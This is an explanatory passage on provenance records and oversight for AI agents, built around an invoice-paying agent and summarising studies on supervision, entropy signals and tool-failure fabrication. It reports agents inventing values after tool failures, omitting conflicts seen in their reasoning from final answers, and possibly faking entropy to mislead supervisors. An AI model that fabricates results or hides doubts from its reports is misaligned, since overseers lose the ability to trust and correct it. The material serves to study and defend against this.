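Several proposals from 2026 would have agents record where each belief came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives every stored item a role, such as an observed event, a report by a named party or a hypothesis. The system may draw conclusions from a hypothesis but can never reclassify the hypothesis as an observation. Before the agent states something about itself or its user, a separate check traces the claim through the records to its original sources.

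The same records can expose false agreement, because two items count as independent only if they share no original source. The agent's note about an email would not be independent of that email.

In 24 test cases, the check released all five supported statements and none of the 19 unsupported ones. Two simpler rules released 19 and 18 of the unsupported statements. He and Yu wrote the cases by hand in a structured form, so the tests show that the rules work as designed, but not how well a language model would convert ordinary emails into that form.

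He and Yu are clear that a supported claim may be false. For the invoice agent, the gaps would look like this:

| What the record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The invoice came from the supplier's email account | Whether someone else was using the account |
| Nobody has altered the invoice since it arrived | Whether it was true when it arrived |
| Two messages have different original sources | Whether one person wrote both |
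| The manager had approved the order when the agent checked | Whether the approval still holds when the agent pays |

The last gap has a partial remedy. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, consider a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's certificate, which the issuer revokes before the agent places the order. The stored copy is intact but no longer applies. Their system rechecks such facts when the agent acts and prevents them from changing until the order is complete. A prototype stopped every problem the researchers introduced and added about 3 milliseconds per transaction.

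### Judging an agent by its text alone

A manager who reads only the agent's reports is in the same position as the agent reading invoices. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a user who reads "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline" has to trust that the agent checked the mailbox, found three emails and described them correctly.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that a model's stated confidence can be misleading about whether its answers are correct. They asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one fabricated answer, the correct one would have the higher confidence only 28 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

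They also prove two impossibility results. The first concerns a model that sees only a question, such as what Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. But the question is the same in both cases, so the probability of each response is too. The model therefore can't respond correctly at least 90 per cent of the time in both cases, because the probabilities of reporting the conclusion and declining to answer would add up to at least 180 per cent.

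This result doesn't apply to a model that can look up the study, so the second result concerns training. A supervisor who sees a plausible answer but can't practically check it has to reward it equally whether it is true or invented, so the reward can't teach the model to tell the difference. Adding supervisors can help if one of them goes back to the original evidence, but not if each one sees only what the last one passed on. The result covers only answers that are impractical to check, so it doesn't show that supervision is useless in general.

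Mason and Anand's escape is to give the supervisor a number from inside the model. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next words. They tested it on four small models with 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The supervisor could check a limited share of the answers and used different signals to choose which:

| How the supervisor chose | Accuracy after checking 10% | Accuracy after checking 30% |
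|---|---|---|
| **No checking** | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| **By length of answer** | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| **By entropy** | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| **By entropy, with a lookup for citations** | 81.1% | 91.8% |

Entropy beat answer length by only a few points, so most of the gain came from checking. Entropy also misled the supervisor about citations, because models invented them more fluently than they recalled real ones. Honest refusals can look the same as confident answers, and nobody knows whether training could teach a model to fake its entropy. Many providers also don't disclose entropy.

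The first proof implies a deeper limit on entropy. If the model and the question are the same in both of Dr Yamamoto's worlds, the entropy is the same too. It can therefore be evidence of what the model learned, but not of whether a document is true. For example, entropy can be zero when a model copies a false account number from an invoice.

Other internal evidence may be more useful to the manager. When Yang and colleagues' agents adopted false results from search or the code executor, only 4.2 per cent of their final answers included a warning to the user. Yet two Qwen models had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88 to 96 per cent of the runs where they adopted a false calculation. A manager who saw that reasoning would have had many warnings that were missing from the final answers. In three models, a simple statistical test on internal activity could also distinguish true calculations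 from altered ones almost perfectly, though the researchers had trained it on examples of both, so it might miss a new kind of falsehood.

### The invoice agent before and after a second source

The assessor starts with the agent as the company first built it. This version can pay up to £20,000 a day, and staff compare its payments with the suppliers' statements once a month. Over 21 working days, the company could lose up to £420,000 to false invoices before anyone noticed.

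The company then adds a register of suppliers and a list of open purchase orders, which its purchasing staff maintain. They confirm each supplier's bank account by phone before entering it. Ordinary software, separate from the language model, blocks any payment that doesn't match both records. The findings change as follows:

| Question | Email only | Email, register and orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies the facts?** | The sender, including through the agent's notes | The sender and the purchasing staff |
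| **Can the system refuse an invoice?** | Sometimes, if the model finds it odd | Always, if it doesn't match the records |
| **What can't it tell apart?** | A real change of bank account and a false one | The same two emails, but either one now stops the payment |
| **How far can a sender move it?** | £20,000 a day, to any account | The value of open orders, to registered accounts |
| **What do its checks miss?** | Any well-made false invoice | A real supplier that bills for goods it hasn't delivered |
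| **How many independent sources are there?** | One | Two, if nobody can change the register by email |
| **Is there an active test?** | No | A phone call to the number already in the register |

As with two gauges, a conflict between the email and the register doesn't show which is right. The phone call can settle it, but only if staff use the number they already had, because a number from the new email would lead back to the sender.

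The second source would lose its value if the agent could update the register from emails, because one false message could then change both records. Yang and colleagues tested agents on tasks that needed two tools. The agents got more than 98 per cent of the tasks right when the tools returned correct results, and 20 to 26 per cent when both returned false results. The assessor should therefore send a test copy of the system a false change of bank account and check that the register stays the same.

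The assessor should also disconnect the register to see how the agent responds. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents made up a value or a reason for not giving one in 10 to 25 per cent of cases. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut this by about nine tenths. The invoice agent might likewise report a match it never found, so separate software has to make the comparison and hold the payment when the register doesn't respond.

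The new records still can't show whether the goods arrived. If open orders total £60,000, dishonest suppliers could collect that much without delivering anything. The company could close this gap by requiring a delivery record from the warehouse before each payment, provided that warehouse staff count the goods themselves instead of copying the figures from the invoice.
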